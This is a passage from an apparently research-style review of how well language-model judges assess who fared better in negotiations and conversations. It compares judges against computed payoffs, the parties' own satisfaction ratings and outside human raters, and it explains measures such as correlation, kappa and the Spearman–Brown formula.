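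A pair-by-pair check would have been useful because different measures of success can favour different buyers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the buyer, the fixed price schedule earned an average profit of $40.60 per attempt and closed 67% of its deals, while the coached version earned $19.60 and closed nearly all of its deals. A judge that put too much weight on reaching an agreement would probably prefer the coached version, even though it was less profitable. The study did not show these negotiations to its judge, so we don't know which buyer it would have chosen.

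Neither the judge nor the computed score assessed the seller's welfare, and the researchers list this focus on buyers as a limitation. We can sometimes infer how the seller did. If two negotiations end with the same item sold at different prices, the one that is better for the buyer is worse for the seller. But if one of them ends without a sale, both sides may have done worse in it. Without a sale, the camera buyer would have missed the $20 gain and the seller the $80 gain. We can't tell from the judge's choice in either case whether the buyer or the seller came out ahead.

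### Values that the transcript does not reveal

A judge can read a deal correctly, make no arithmetic mistakes and still get a payoff wrong because it doesn't know what the items were worth to one of the parties. Albayaydh and Zhao had this problem when they found the two agreements that their program had missed. They could not calculate how good those deals were because they had saved the conversations without the agents' values.

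Their game also shows how a deal can mislead a judge who doesn't know what each party values. Two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent gets 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B, and the other has the opposite values. If they split everything equally, each earns 150 points. If each takes all of the good it prefers, each earns 200. A judge who doesn't know these values might well call the equal split fair and miss that both agents could have earned 50 more points.

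Hidden values matter more in some deals than in others. Suppose campers A and B each assign 5, 4 and 3 points per unit to three goods, in some order, and a judge knows only A's order. In one deal, A has 19 points, and B gets two units of water and three of firewood. B's six possible orders give totals of 17, 18, 19, 21, 22 and 23. B is ahead in three cases, behind in two and tied in one, so even a perfect judge would have to guess who did better. If the dialogue shows that B values firewood most, only 21 and 23 remain, and B is certainly ahead.

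In other deals the judge can name the better-off party without this information. In Pan and colleagues' example, the agent's user gets 16 points. The partner never reveals which items matter most, but gets two firewood, two food and one water, which are worth between 19 and 21 points however the same three values are assigned to the items. The judge can also compare C and D, since C has 21 points and D can have no more than 17. These conclusions depend on a rule, absent from real disputes, that makes all the items together worth 36 points to each player.

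Models can infer some hidden values from what people say. Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-4 complete campsite dialogues and asked about the partner's priorities. It named the most important item correctly 79.2% of the time and the least important 69.2% of the time, compared with about 30% for always giving the most common answer. Getting the partner's full order of priorities right requires both answers, so GPT-4 did so in somewhere between 48.4% and 69.2% of dialogues. In the job negotiations, with five issues to choose from, GPT-3.5 was right about 20% of the time, no better than chance.

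The newer results come from agents that infer their opponent's position while negotiating, a task similar but not identical to a judge's. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) extracted agents' beliefs from their written reasoning and checked them against the partner's true preferences. Agents that had not been told those preferences still did better than chance. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), where agents negotiate over a price, GPT-5.4 identified its opponent's stance correctly 44.0% of the time, and the much older GPT-4o-mini did so 38.9% of the time. The margins of error are 5.7 and 3.2 points, so the two models may be equally good. Judging by these figures, newer models have improved far less at reading an opponent than at arithmetic.

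Estimates of payoffs can also be less accurate for some parties than for others. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), one agent estimated how the other five parties in a six-party negotiation scored the possible outcomes. The mean squared error ranged from 96 for one party to 238 for another, or typical errors of about 10 and 15 points. A judge with estimates like these would assess some parties more reliably than others, but the figures don't show whether it would rate a given party too high or too low.

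One likely cause of such differences is how forcefully people express themselves. *MIND* (2026), a system of agents that plan a trip together, instructs each agent to guess how much the others care from the strength of their language. Words such as "must" and "essential" indicate a priority of 9 or 10 out of 10, while "prefer" and "nice to have" indicate 1 to 4. This rule is sensible when people are frank, but it would give a low rating to a traveller who badly needs a ground-floor room and politely says she would prefer one. A judge that used the same rule would underestimate her loss if she didn't get the room, even if its arithmetic was correct.

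Private thoughts don't always reveal the true values either. In the camera negotiation that ended at $480, the seller began by privately setting the lowest acceptable price at just above $400, but later thought of $450 as "below my cost". A judge that believed the later statement would conclude that a sale at $450 would leave the seller worse off, when the seller would actually make a profit of nearly $50.

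Researchers can have the model score the same transcripts twice, once with both parties' values and once without. Any errors it makes with the values come from reading or arithmetic, and the additional errors it makes without them come from having to guess the values. Kwon and colleagues gave the model one player's values and Gemp and colleagues gave it both players' values, but neither study compared scores with and without both players' values on the same dialogues.

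### What the games leave out

Kwon and colleagues point out that the players' values in these games never change, whereas real people often discover what they want as they talk. Players also cannot split a single item. The scoring assumes that values add up, so a third unit of water is worth as much as the first, even to a camper who could drink only two.

The payoff doesn't measure anything outside the deal. A camper who gets 19 points after being lied to scores the same as one who gets 19 points from a friendly neighbour. The points don't record whether two neighbours would camp beside each other again, whether they kept their promises, or what happened to the children who were relying on the food.

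Without fixed values, there may be nothing to check a judge against. Gemp and colleagues also studied debates, in which a language model read the arguments and gave each player a 0 or a 1. That verdict was the payoff, so they had no independent number to check it against.

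## Comparisons with what the parties themselves report

When no point values were set for the outcomes in advance, researchers can ask the parties how things went, then have a model predict each party's answer from the transcript. This test also covers things that points leave out, such as whether someone felt cheated. But it measures how well a model predicts what people say about their outcomes, and people can be wrong about how well they did.

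### Satisfaction with a negotiation

After each negotiation, the campsite players answered two questions on five-point scales: "How satisfied are you with the negotiation outcome?" and "How much do you like your opponent?" (Chawla, Clever and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues*). Kwon and colleagues showed GPT-4 the whole dialogue from one player's side and had it predict both players' answers.

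GPT-4's predictions of players' satisfaction had a correlation of only 0.3 with the players' own ratings. It sometimes classed a satisfied player as dissatisfied, or the reverse. For the partner's answers, its correlation was 0.39, the best of any model in the study. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves, a correlation of *r* would mean putting a share 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π of all pairs in the right order. That share is about 60% for 0.3 and 63% for 0.39, compared with 50% for guessing.

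The players' points were at least as good a guide to their satisfaction as GPT-4's predictions. In the full collection of campsite negotiations, satisfaction had a correlation of 0.376 with points, so a program that used only each player's points might have beaten GPT-4. The samples differ, since Kwon and colleagues used at most 200 test cases per task. GPT-4 was also bad at adding up points without writing out the steps, so better arithmetic might have improved its predictions of satisfaction.

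GPT-4 also understated strong liking. When partners reported liking the player very much, it predicted a neutral or slightly positive rating more than half the time. If camper A ends up extremely fond of B while B likes A only slightly, a judge that does this could give both the same rating.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that information about players' backgrounds, personalities and expressed emotions could improve such predictions. But the emotions expressed in a chat can be misleading. Chawla, Clever and colleagues found that about 15% of campsite messages contained an emoticon, and nearly 80% of those used the one for joy. Players used it when they agreed or made small talk, but sometimes also with a strict offer. They used the sad one to disagree, to stress their own needs and to sympathise with their partner's.

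Later studies of other kinds of conversation have found similarly weak agreement. In *Evaluating Speech-to-Text x LLM x Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the quality of interviews conducted by AI, and its scores consistently correlated only weakly with candidates' satisfaction. However, the judge was not predicting satisfaction, and not every candidate left a rating. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested more directly whether four judges could predict which parts of an AI system's personalised reports researchers would like or dislike. The judges had the same background material as the researchers, plus six worked examples, but did no better than always giving the more common answer.

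The closest recent test to Kwon and colleagues' is *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, which used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers who had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes. The researchers combined both speakers' survey answers, on matters such as enjoyment, into one score per conversation, so the test can't compare the two speakers. The best correlation between a model's ratings and that score was 0.32 for a model given the audio and 0.28 for one given the transcript. Both were small open models, so stronger ones might do better.

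These judges could tell very good conversations from very bad ones. In pairs that matched one of the 91 most successful conversations with one of the 35 least successful, the best judge ranked about 94% correctly, but always choosing the longer transcript was right 83% of the time. In a harder set of pairs, no judge reached 70%, and choosing the longer transcript was right 61% of the time.

### A dispute over a basketball jersey

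Disputes arouse stronger feelings than campsite bargaining, so a party's words may reveal more about how satisfied they are. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit et al., 2025) collects thousands of text-chat disputes among participants from over 75 countries. One participant plays a buyer who paid $75 for a jersey as a present for a terminally ill nephew. The buyer is told that the website called it a Kobe Bryant jersey, but that a different player's jersey arrived. The other participant plays the seller, who is told that the website never named a player and that all sales are final. Each has posted a hostile review of the other. They argue over a refund, the two reviews and an apology, and either can walk away.

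Unlike the campsite players, these participants choose their own values by dividing 100 points among the issues before the chat. If they reach an agreement, a participant's payoff is

*U* = Σ *w*ᵢ × *ℓ*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the number of points the participant gave to issue *i*, and *ℓ*ᵢ is how fully they got what they wanted on it, from 0 to 1. Suppose a buyer puts 70 points on the refund and 30 on an apology, then gets a partial refund, which counts as 0.5, and no apology. The payoff is 70 × 0.5 + 30 × 0 = 35 points. That buyer would receive 35% of the $3 bonus, or $1.05. If the parties reach no agreement, each receives $0.70.

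After the dispute, participants answered eight questions from the *Subjective Value Inventory*, a questionnaire that Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu published in 2006. It covers four kinds of feeling about a negotiation:

| Dimension | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Did I get a good deal? |
| Process | Was the process fair? |
| Self | Did I lose face? |
| Relationship | Would I work with my partner again? |

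A party can score high on one dimension and low on another. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) cites the 2006 research as finding that people may be happier with the process or the relationship even when they gained less. Hale and colleagues used the inventory partly because such feelings predict people's later negotiating decisions better than the economic result does. Only the first dimension concerns the deal itself, so a judge that predicted the other three well could still be wrong about who got the better deal.

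### Predicting feelings from the emotions in a dispute

In *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025) tested how well they could predict these feelings from only the emotions expressed in the messages, using 2,025 of the disputes between people. GPT-4o read each message together with the conversation before it, and divided a total weight of 1 among joy, anger, fear, sadness, surprise, compassion and neutral. For example, a threat to report the seller to the authorities would get a weight of 1 for anger.

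The researchers then averaged the weights over each dialogue and fitted equations of the form

rating ≈ *c* + *β*₁ × anger + *β*₂ × compassion + *β*₃ × joy + …

with a separate equation for each role and each dimension of the inventory. They chose the constant *c* and the *β*s to bring the predictions as close as possible to the participants' actual answers. *R*² measures the fit: it is the share of the variation in the answers that the equation accounts for, from 0 to 1.

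This part of the study used 406 of the 2,025 disputes. The average *R*² across the four dimensions was 0.267, compared with 0.112 when the emotion labels came from T5, an older and much smaller language model. In earlier research on the campsite negotiations, anger explained only about 5% of the variation in satisfaction.

Buyers were easier to predict than sellers. The labels explained almost half the variation in buyers' feelings about the process and about the relationship. If the average of 0.267 gives equal weight to both roles, the labels must have explained only about a fifth of the variation, on average, in buyers' other two dimensions and all four of the sellers'. Sellers may be harder to predict because they hide their feelings more. Rakshit and colleagues found that buyers began angrier than sellers, and suggest that sellers were following the custom that customer-service staff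 stay pleasant. If so, a judge that relied on tone would have less evidence about the seller than about the buyer.

These results come from a statistical model fitted to the participants' own answers, not from a judge's verdict. GPT-4o only labelled the emotions, and the fitting determined how much weight each one received. If a judge assumed that angry buyers were twice as unhappy as they really are, the fitting would correct the error by halving the weight on anger, but a judge scoring a new transcript has no such correction. The study therefore shows that the wording of a dispute contains a good deal of information about how the parties feel, but not that a judge would use that information correctly.

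Hale and colleagues also tested such equations on disputes not used to fit them. They fitted the equations to half of the disputes between two Americans, then predicted the feelings of participants in other disputes, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The table shows the average share of variation explained.

| Country | Both parties from this country | Parties from different countries |
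|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.5% |
| Canada | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Mexico | 13.7% | 17.0% |
| South Africa | 4.7% | 15.7% |

The American result is not far below the earlier average, so choosing the weights after seeing the answers doesn't fully explain the good fit. But the equations worked much less well for Mexicans, and hardly at all for disputes between two South Africans. Hale and colleagues can't tell whether GPT-4o misread the emotions of people from some countries or whether the same emotion goes with different feelings about the outcome in those countries. In either case, a judge with American habits of interpretation could make larger errors about a South African party than about an American one. The percentages don't show whether it would rate the South African party too high or too low.

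Neither paper asked a model how well each side had done. The collection would suit such a test because it has a payoff and a self-report for each party in every dispute.

### Emotions as authors and readers see them

A judge's errors about feelings might come from the model or from a lack of information in the text. Comparing models with human readers helps to separate these explanations. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States. The participants marked every emotion they had expressed in each of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions or "neutral".

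Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and racial group, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the same posts. The researchers compared the majority vote of each group of labellers with the author's own labels.

Both people and models agreed poorly with the authors. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0, the level expected by chance, to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models did somewhat better overall:

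| Labellers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the author's background | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People with a different background | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Precision is the share of a group's emotion labels that the author also chose. Recall is the share of the author's labels that the group found, and F1 combines the two. The models' advantage came entirely from recall. They found half of the authors' labels, while people found less than a third, but the models' labels were no more likely to match the author's than those of people who shared the author's background.

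People who shared the author's background did slightly better (median kappa 0.28) than those who didn't (0.24). Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made a statistically significant difference to their labels, but their typical scores stayed the same. Telling a judge each party's demographics would therefore probably help little, at least if the judge is a model from 2024 or earlier, as all of these were.

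The posts help to explain the disagreement. Labellers did well when an author wrote "happy" or "thank you", but badly with a post that introduced a pet dove with a smiley, which its author had marked as love, excitement and optimism. Other authors marked emotional-sounding posts as neutral. Some authors may have labelled their posts carelessly, and Li and colleagues could not check what anyone had really felt. A post is also much shorter than a negotiation and usually shows only one person's side.

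Li and colleagues also found that the models generally agreed with one another more than people did, so here too several models could share the same mistake.

### What a person's earlier answers add

Models predict people's ratings much better when they are given more information about the person. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion. Participants described their views at length, rated how well each of five statements captured their opinion, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained each rating. GPT-4o then predicted each of the 500 ratings from the participant's written views and their ratings and explanations for the other four statements.

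The average error was 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two true ratings differed, GPT-4o's predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, and most of the mistakes involved ratings only one step apart.

GPT-4o did almost as well when both ratings in a pair were for the same statement, putting 83.3% of pairs in the right order. This result is the most relevant to judges, because comparing how two people rate one statement resembles comparing how two parties rate one deal. It also shows that GPT-4o's accuracy did not depend only on which statements were popular. When both ratings came from the same person, it ordered 87.4% of pairs correctly, so its accuracy did not depend only on who gave high ratings either.

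Fish and colleagues included so much of each person's earlier answers for two reasons. The written views show what the person cares about, and the four ratings show how that person uses the scale. Two people might like a statement equally, but one calls the fit "excellent" and the other "good". A model given their other ratings can adjust for this, whereas a judge with only a transcript would have to guess. The 86.7% reflects all of this information together, so it doesn't show how much each part helped.

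The task was also easier than judging a negotiation. The five statements took distinct positions on abortion, and participants had written between 124 and 1,324 words about their views. If someone has explained at length why abortion should be legal, it is easy to predict how they will rate a statement that calls for a ban. The ratings also measured how well a statement represented a person rather than how well off anyone was after an agreement.

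A model could ask the parties directly instead of relying on earlier answers. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), 38 students prepared for a simulated dispute with roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them talked to an AI mediator built on GPT-4o for 8 to 10 minutes, and 18 talked to a human mediator. A separate part of the AI system predicted each student's preferences from the conversation, and its predictions improved as the conversation went on. By the end, its typical error was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators. The groups were small and the two kinds of mediator spoke to different students, but the result suggests that a short interview could supply some of the information a transcript lacks.

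However, an interview can change the preferences it is meant to uncover. In the same study, 36.6% of the AI mediator's messages contained affirming language, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, by an average of 0.20 points on a five-point scale. Students who talked to a person rated them 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus suspect that the affirmation hardened the students' positions. In a second study, new instructions cut the share of affirming messages to 16.8%. A judge that interviewed one party warmly and the other neutrally could make the first party's losses seem more serious.

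### When people do worse without noticing

So far we have treated the parties' own ratings as the standard that a judge should match. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) raises the possibility that people get worse deals without their ratings showing it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had Claude interview 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each of them a $100 budget. AI agents then traded the employees' belongings for them without human involvement.

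The company ran the marketplace four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed or which run would decide the real exchanges.

On average, an Opus seller received $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

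Participants' average fairness ratings were almost the same for deals made by Opus agents (4.05) and Haiku agents (4.06). But on the rating scale, 1 meant unfair to one party, 7 meant unfair to the other, and 4 was the midpoint. An average near 4 could therefore come from deals that everyone thought fair, or from equal numbers of deals rated 1 and 7.

The averages could even have hidden a disadvantage that participants noticed, depending on what the ends of the scale meant. Anthropic describes them only as unfair to one party and unfair to the other. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 meant unfair to the seller, participants who noticed that Haiku had overpaid would give low ratings, those who noticed that it had sold too cheaply would give high ones, and the two would cancel out. If 1 instead meant "unfair to me", both complaints would lower the average, and the near tie would be much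 better evidence that nobody noticed.

Participants also saw their results from all four runs and ranked them from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 34% of the time.

With only 28 people, however, the test could easily have missed a real preference. Statistical significance at the usual 5% level would have required a split of at least 20 to 8. Even if 65% of all such participants preferred their Opus results, a sample of this size would fall short of that split about 70% of the time. The satisfaction ratings are similarly uncertain. Opus users rated their deals 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the reported significance level implies a margin of error of about half a point either way. Anthropic concludes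 that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. A more cautious reading is that any effect on their ratings was too small for this study to detect.

The sample limits the conclusions in other ways. The participants were 69 volunteers from a single AI company, trading with colleagues they might not have wanted to call unfair. Of these, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. The participants traded mostly inexpensive belongings they had chosen to give up, so a few dollars may have mattered less to them than which items they ended up with. People selling a house or settling a divorce would probably examine the terms more closely.

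People can also be satisfied with worse results when those results aren't measured by price. *GAUGE* includes a set of maths tutoring conversations that people rated from 1 to 10. Of those rated 8 or higher, 38.7% were verifiably incorrect. A student who doesn't know the right answer may have no reason to be dissatisfied with a wrong one, just as a seller who never sees the $65 offer may be content with $38.

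No judge assessed the outcomes in Project Deal. A judge that predicted the participants' ratings perfectly would have given Opus and Haiku users almost the same score and missed the difference in price. It would have found that difference by looking only at prices, but then it would have had no reason to question one agent's purchase of a snowboard identical to the one its user already owned.

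## Comparisons with people who read the same transcript

When researchers have neither payoffs nor the parties' own ratings, they usually ask outside raters to read the transcripts, then compare the judge's ratings with theirs. Outside raters see both sides of an exchange and have no stake in it, so they may notice a bad deal that a party missed. But agreement shows only that the judge rates transcripts much as people do, and both could be wrong about how well off the parties are.

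### Seven scores for each character

Later studies rely on a comparison that Zhou and colleagues made in 2023 for SOTOPIA, their set of simulated social encounters. They used GPT-4 to draft 90 scenarios, which they edited by hand, and 40 characters, each with a personality, an occupation and a secret. Two players, either language models or people, take the roles. Both know the setting, but each sees only their own goal. Friends can also read each other's profiles, except for the secrets, but strangers cannot. The players take turns to speak, gesture or act until one leaves or they reach 20 turns.

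GPT-4 and the outside raters then scored each character on seven dimensions. The table's last two columns give the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the raters' average, first for characters played by models, then for characters played by people.

| Dimension | Range | What it covers | Model players | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
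| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Earnings, job security and similar gains | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Effect on relationships, status and reputation | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the character behaved naturally and in character | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws | 0.33 | 0.42 |
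| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether the character kept its secrets | 0.22 | none given |

The first three dimensions come closest to welfare. Goal completion fits the view that people are well off when they get what they want. Financial benefit resembles a payoff, except that the judge estimates it instead of calculating it. The relationship score covers whether the two parties could deal with each other again, which the campsite points leave out.

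Goal completion still depends on how ambitious the goal was. If the buyer hopes to pay $80 for the chair and the seller hopes to get $90, both fall short of their goals at $85, though both may be better off than without a sale. A character with an easy goal could score 10 and gain very little. So a buyer who scores 8 on goal completion didn't necessarily gain more than a seller who scores 6.

Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4's scores against human ratings on 200 episodes. Several crowd workers who had passed a screening rated each character and explained their ratings, and GPT-4 followed the same instructions. The workers' agreement with each other was 0.503 on a version of kappa, which Zhou and colleagues call moderate. More than 74% of GPT-4's scores were within one standard deviation of the workers' average. When GPT-4 disagreed with that average, it tended to score higher, especially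 on secrets and social rules.

The drop from 0.62 to 0.34 for finances suggests that when a person bargains with an AI agent, GPT-4's financial scores may reflect the person's outcome less accurately than the agent's. However, people played only the 20 scenarios that were hardest for GPT-4, so the drop may be due to the scenarios rather than the players. The correlations also pool characters from all the episodes, so they don't measure how often GPT-4 and the workers agreed on which of two characters in the same episode did better.

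These figures apply to one version of GPT-4 from 2023. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) cites them to justify using GPT-4o, a different model, to score the agents trained in that study. The paper also tried Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B as judges, and Llama tended to give higher scores. It warns that nobody had checked either against people in SOTOPIA.

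### High goal scores for plans that fail

A newer test compares SOTOPIA's goal scores with outcomes that a program can check. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents settle everyday matters, such as how two neighbours should split a $240 fence repair bill. Each agent had private information, such as the most it could pay. After the conversation, each separately recorded the plan it thought they had agreed on. A program checked that the two records matched and met both agents' private conditions. A language model then checked that the conversation supported the records, for instance that neither agent had claimed authority it didn't have.

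Qwen3.8-Max, a 2026 model, gave the SOTOPIA scores. Of the conversations it scored at least 8 out of 10 for goal completion, 36% failed one or both checks. The scores could also rank agents in the wrong order. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54), but the program accepted 74% of Luna's plans, compared with 87% of Gemini's.

A failed check doesn't always mean somebody ended up badly off, since two records can differ over a detail. The goal score also describes one agent, while the program checks the conditions of both, so one neighbour could deserve a high score for a plan the other can't afford. In a small blinded pilot, two human experts agreed with the program's verdict in every case, so people can apparently recognise these failures when asked about them directly.

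### Two tests of newer judges

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between people and recent models. In its social scenes, two models each write the next reply for the same character. In one scene, Alex, whose company has just raised money, meets Jamie, a former colleague whose department is being reorganised, and the models reply as Alex. A rater then decides which reply is better, or whether both are good or both are poor.

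For a test called SocialArena-RewardBench, three experts agreed on labels for 152 such pairs. A randomly chosen human annotator then labelled each pair independently and matched the experts on 127 of them (84%). GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max each matched the experts on 65 to 68 pairs (43% to 45%). The models' written explanations were close enough to the experts' to count as a match in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 76% for the human annotators. Wang and colleagues had trained their annotators for this task, which may account for some of the gap.

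In *Simple Agents, Biased Judges*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026) used whole conversations instead of single replies. Three AI characters chatted about topics such as recipes or planning an imaginary heist. Eight graduate students read pairs of these conversations side by side and decided which was more natural, which was more engaging and which they preferred overall, with ties allowed. Across 319 comparisons, the students' agreement with three model judges on overall preference, measured by kappa, was 0.11 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.18 for Gemini 3 Flash. Kappa was 0.29 among the students and 0.68 among the models.

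Ties explain part of the disagreement. The students called a tie in about 21% of comparisons, while the judges almost never did, despite being instructed to consider it. A judge that never calls a tie can match the students in at most about 79% of comparisons. The three judges matched them in 46% to 49%. Excluding the students' ties, the judges picked the students' winner about 58% to 62% of the time, a little better than guessing.

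The judges also strongly preferred conversations written by GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 chose them in all 50 comparisons they appeared in, Gemini in 96% and Llama in 86%, while the students chose them in only 44%. All three judges tended to favour models that wrote longer turns. Samanta and colleagues then shuffled the turns of ten GPT-5.1 conversations and paired them with intact conversations by Qwen 3 30B. Both judges they tried chose the shuffled version every time.

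A judge that ignored the order of turns in a negotiation could not tell a final offer from a withdrawn one. But the test compared the shuffled conversations with weak ones from Qwen, which were also the students' least favourite and won only 18% of their comparisons. The test also used casual chat, where the order of turns matters less than in bargaining.

### Why these figures are not comparable

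It would be wrong to conclude from these results that judges became worse between 2023 and 2026. The studies asked different questions and measured agreement in different ways:

| | What people and judges assessed | Measure | Judges with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | How far one character achieved its goal | Correlation with the average rater | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.503 (a kappa, for the ratings overall) |
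| Wang and colleagues | Which of two replies was better | Share matching the experts' label | 0.43 to 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Samanta and colleagues | Which of two conversations was better | Cohen's kappa | 0.11 to 0.18 | 0.29 |

Only Zhou and colleagues asked how an individual party fared. Ratings of social skill or engagement don't measure this, because a socially skilful reply can leave no one better off and a conversation can be engaging even if one character loses badly.

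The choice of measure can greatly change how closely a model appears to agree with people. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026), GPT-4o and four people scored how well answers met 283 user expectations. The kappa was 0.63, but the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the combined human scores was 0.96. Ordinary kappa counts only exact matches as agreement, while a correlation can be very high even if the scores rarely match exactly.

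Agreement also depends on how difficult the question is. If the four labels in SocialArena-RewardBench were equally common, guessing would match the experts 25% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.25 for the judges and about 0.78 for the human annotators. The students who compared whole conversations agreed far less than those annotators, at 0.29. Preferences between casual conversations are partly a matter of taste, whereas the experts had cross-checked their labels.

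People and models also agreed only weakly on a question closer to one party's interests. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), both rated how well a summary of a public debate represented one person's written opinion. Their ratings correlated at around 0.30 to 0.35 at best, and no correlation in the study exceeded 0.4.

### Actions, reasons and tone

An overall agreement figure can combine things a judge assesses well with things it assesses badly. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) studied AI agents playing the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects. They have up to five rounds to agree, and both get nothing if they don't. The researchers told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, and had it write down its reasoning before it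 acted.

Three of the researchers and GPT-4o then checked 162 samples of this reasoning. They judged whether each proposal or decision followed from the agent's reasoning, and whether the reasoning suited the character the agent had been given. The correlation between GPT-4o's judgments and the researchers' averaged 0.28. It was 0.52 for whether proposals followed from the reasoning, but only 0.03 for whether a responder's reasoning suited its character.

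Yadav and colleagues found that GPT-4o often relied on the final decision, which they call an "action-centric outcome bias". If the agent's action looked sensible, GPT-4o approved reasoning that people had marked down as incoherent. The same bias could make a judge misread welfare. Suppose a responder wants at least $6 but accepts $4 because it has confused its own share with the proposer's. The acceptance looks like a successful deal, and only the reasoning shows that the responder didn't get what it wanted.

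The figure of 0.03 probably exaggerates the problem, because the people also found this question hard. Their agreement was 0.26 and 0.38 on whether the reasoning suited the character, compared with 0.77 and 0.75 on whether proposals and decisions followed from the reasoning. No judge could closely match labels that inconsistent. The study also did not test a judge newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

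Tone seems easier for a judge to assess than moral advice. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, simulated users who became more hostile as they defended some questionable behaviour to a chatbot. Three trained annotators and GPT-4o rated the chatbot's side of 70 conversations from 1 to 10, using the same instructions:

| What they rated | GPT-4o with the average annotator | Reliability of the annotators' average |
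|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Respectful tone | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The first column of figures gives rank correlations, which compare the order of the scores. The second gives an intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the annotators' average contained no noise. The annotators were about as reliable on ethical guidance as on empathy and tone, which doesn't support Deng and colleagues' suggestion that GPT-4o did worse on ethical guidance because people agree less about it. GPT-4o more likely applied a different standard from the one the annotators used.

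These ratings describe how the chatbot behaved, not how the user fared. A chatbot could sound understanding while encouraging someone to follow a plan that will make them lose their job. A judge that recognised the empathy but misjudged the advice would overestimate how much the conversation helped.

### Why averages agree better than single transcripts

Judges often agree with people more closely about an agent's average performance than about a single transcript. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people and three judges rated chatbots' replies on five traits. For 300 single replies, the correlation between people and judges ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse. Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 chatbots raised these correlations to 0.38 for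 deference and 0.78 for guardedness.

Averaging helps because a rater's misreading of one reply and a judge's misreading of another tend to cancel out, while lasting differences between the chatbots remain. Suppose those lasting differences are the only thing that people and judges agree about, and all their errors are independent. If their scores for single transcripts have a correlation of *r*, the correlation between averages over *n* transcripts is

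*r*ₙ = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With *r* = 0.3 and 12 transcripts for each agent, the correlation rises to 3.6/4.3, or 0.84.

Contreras's data show that averaging can help much less than the formula predicts. With an average of 12 replies per chatbot, the formula predicts 0.66 for deference and 0.95 for guardedness, but the observed values were 0.38 and 0.78. One likely reason is that people and judges partly agreed about features of particular replies, and averaging removes that agreement along with the noise. They may also have consistently disagreed about some chatbots, which averaging can't fix.

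The same pattern appears in rankings. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), people and a judge rated 360 conversations between coding agents and simulated users. They agreed only moderately about how coherent each conversation was, but the judge put pairs of systems in the same order as the people 84.3% of the time. Such rankings could help a developer choose between two AI negotiators, but not a mediator assessing one dispute, who needs the judge to be accurate on that single transcript.

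### Why a judge can seem better than a person

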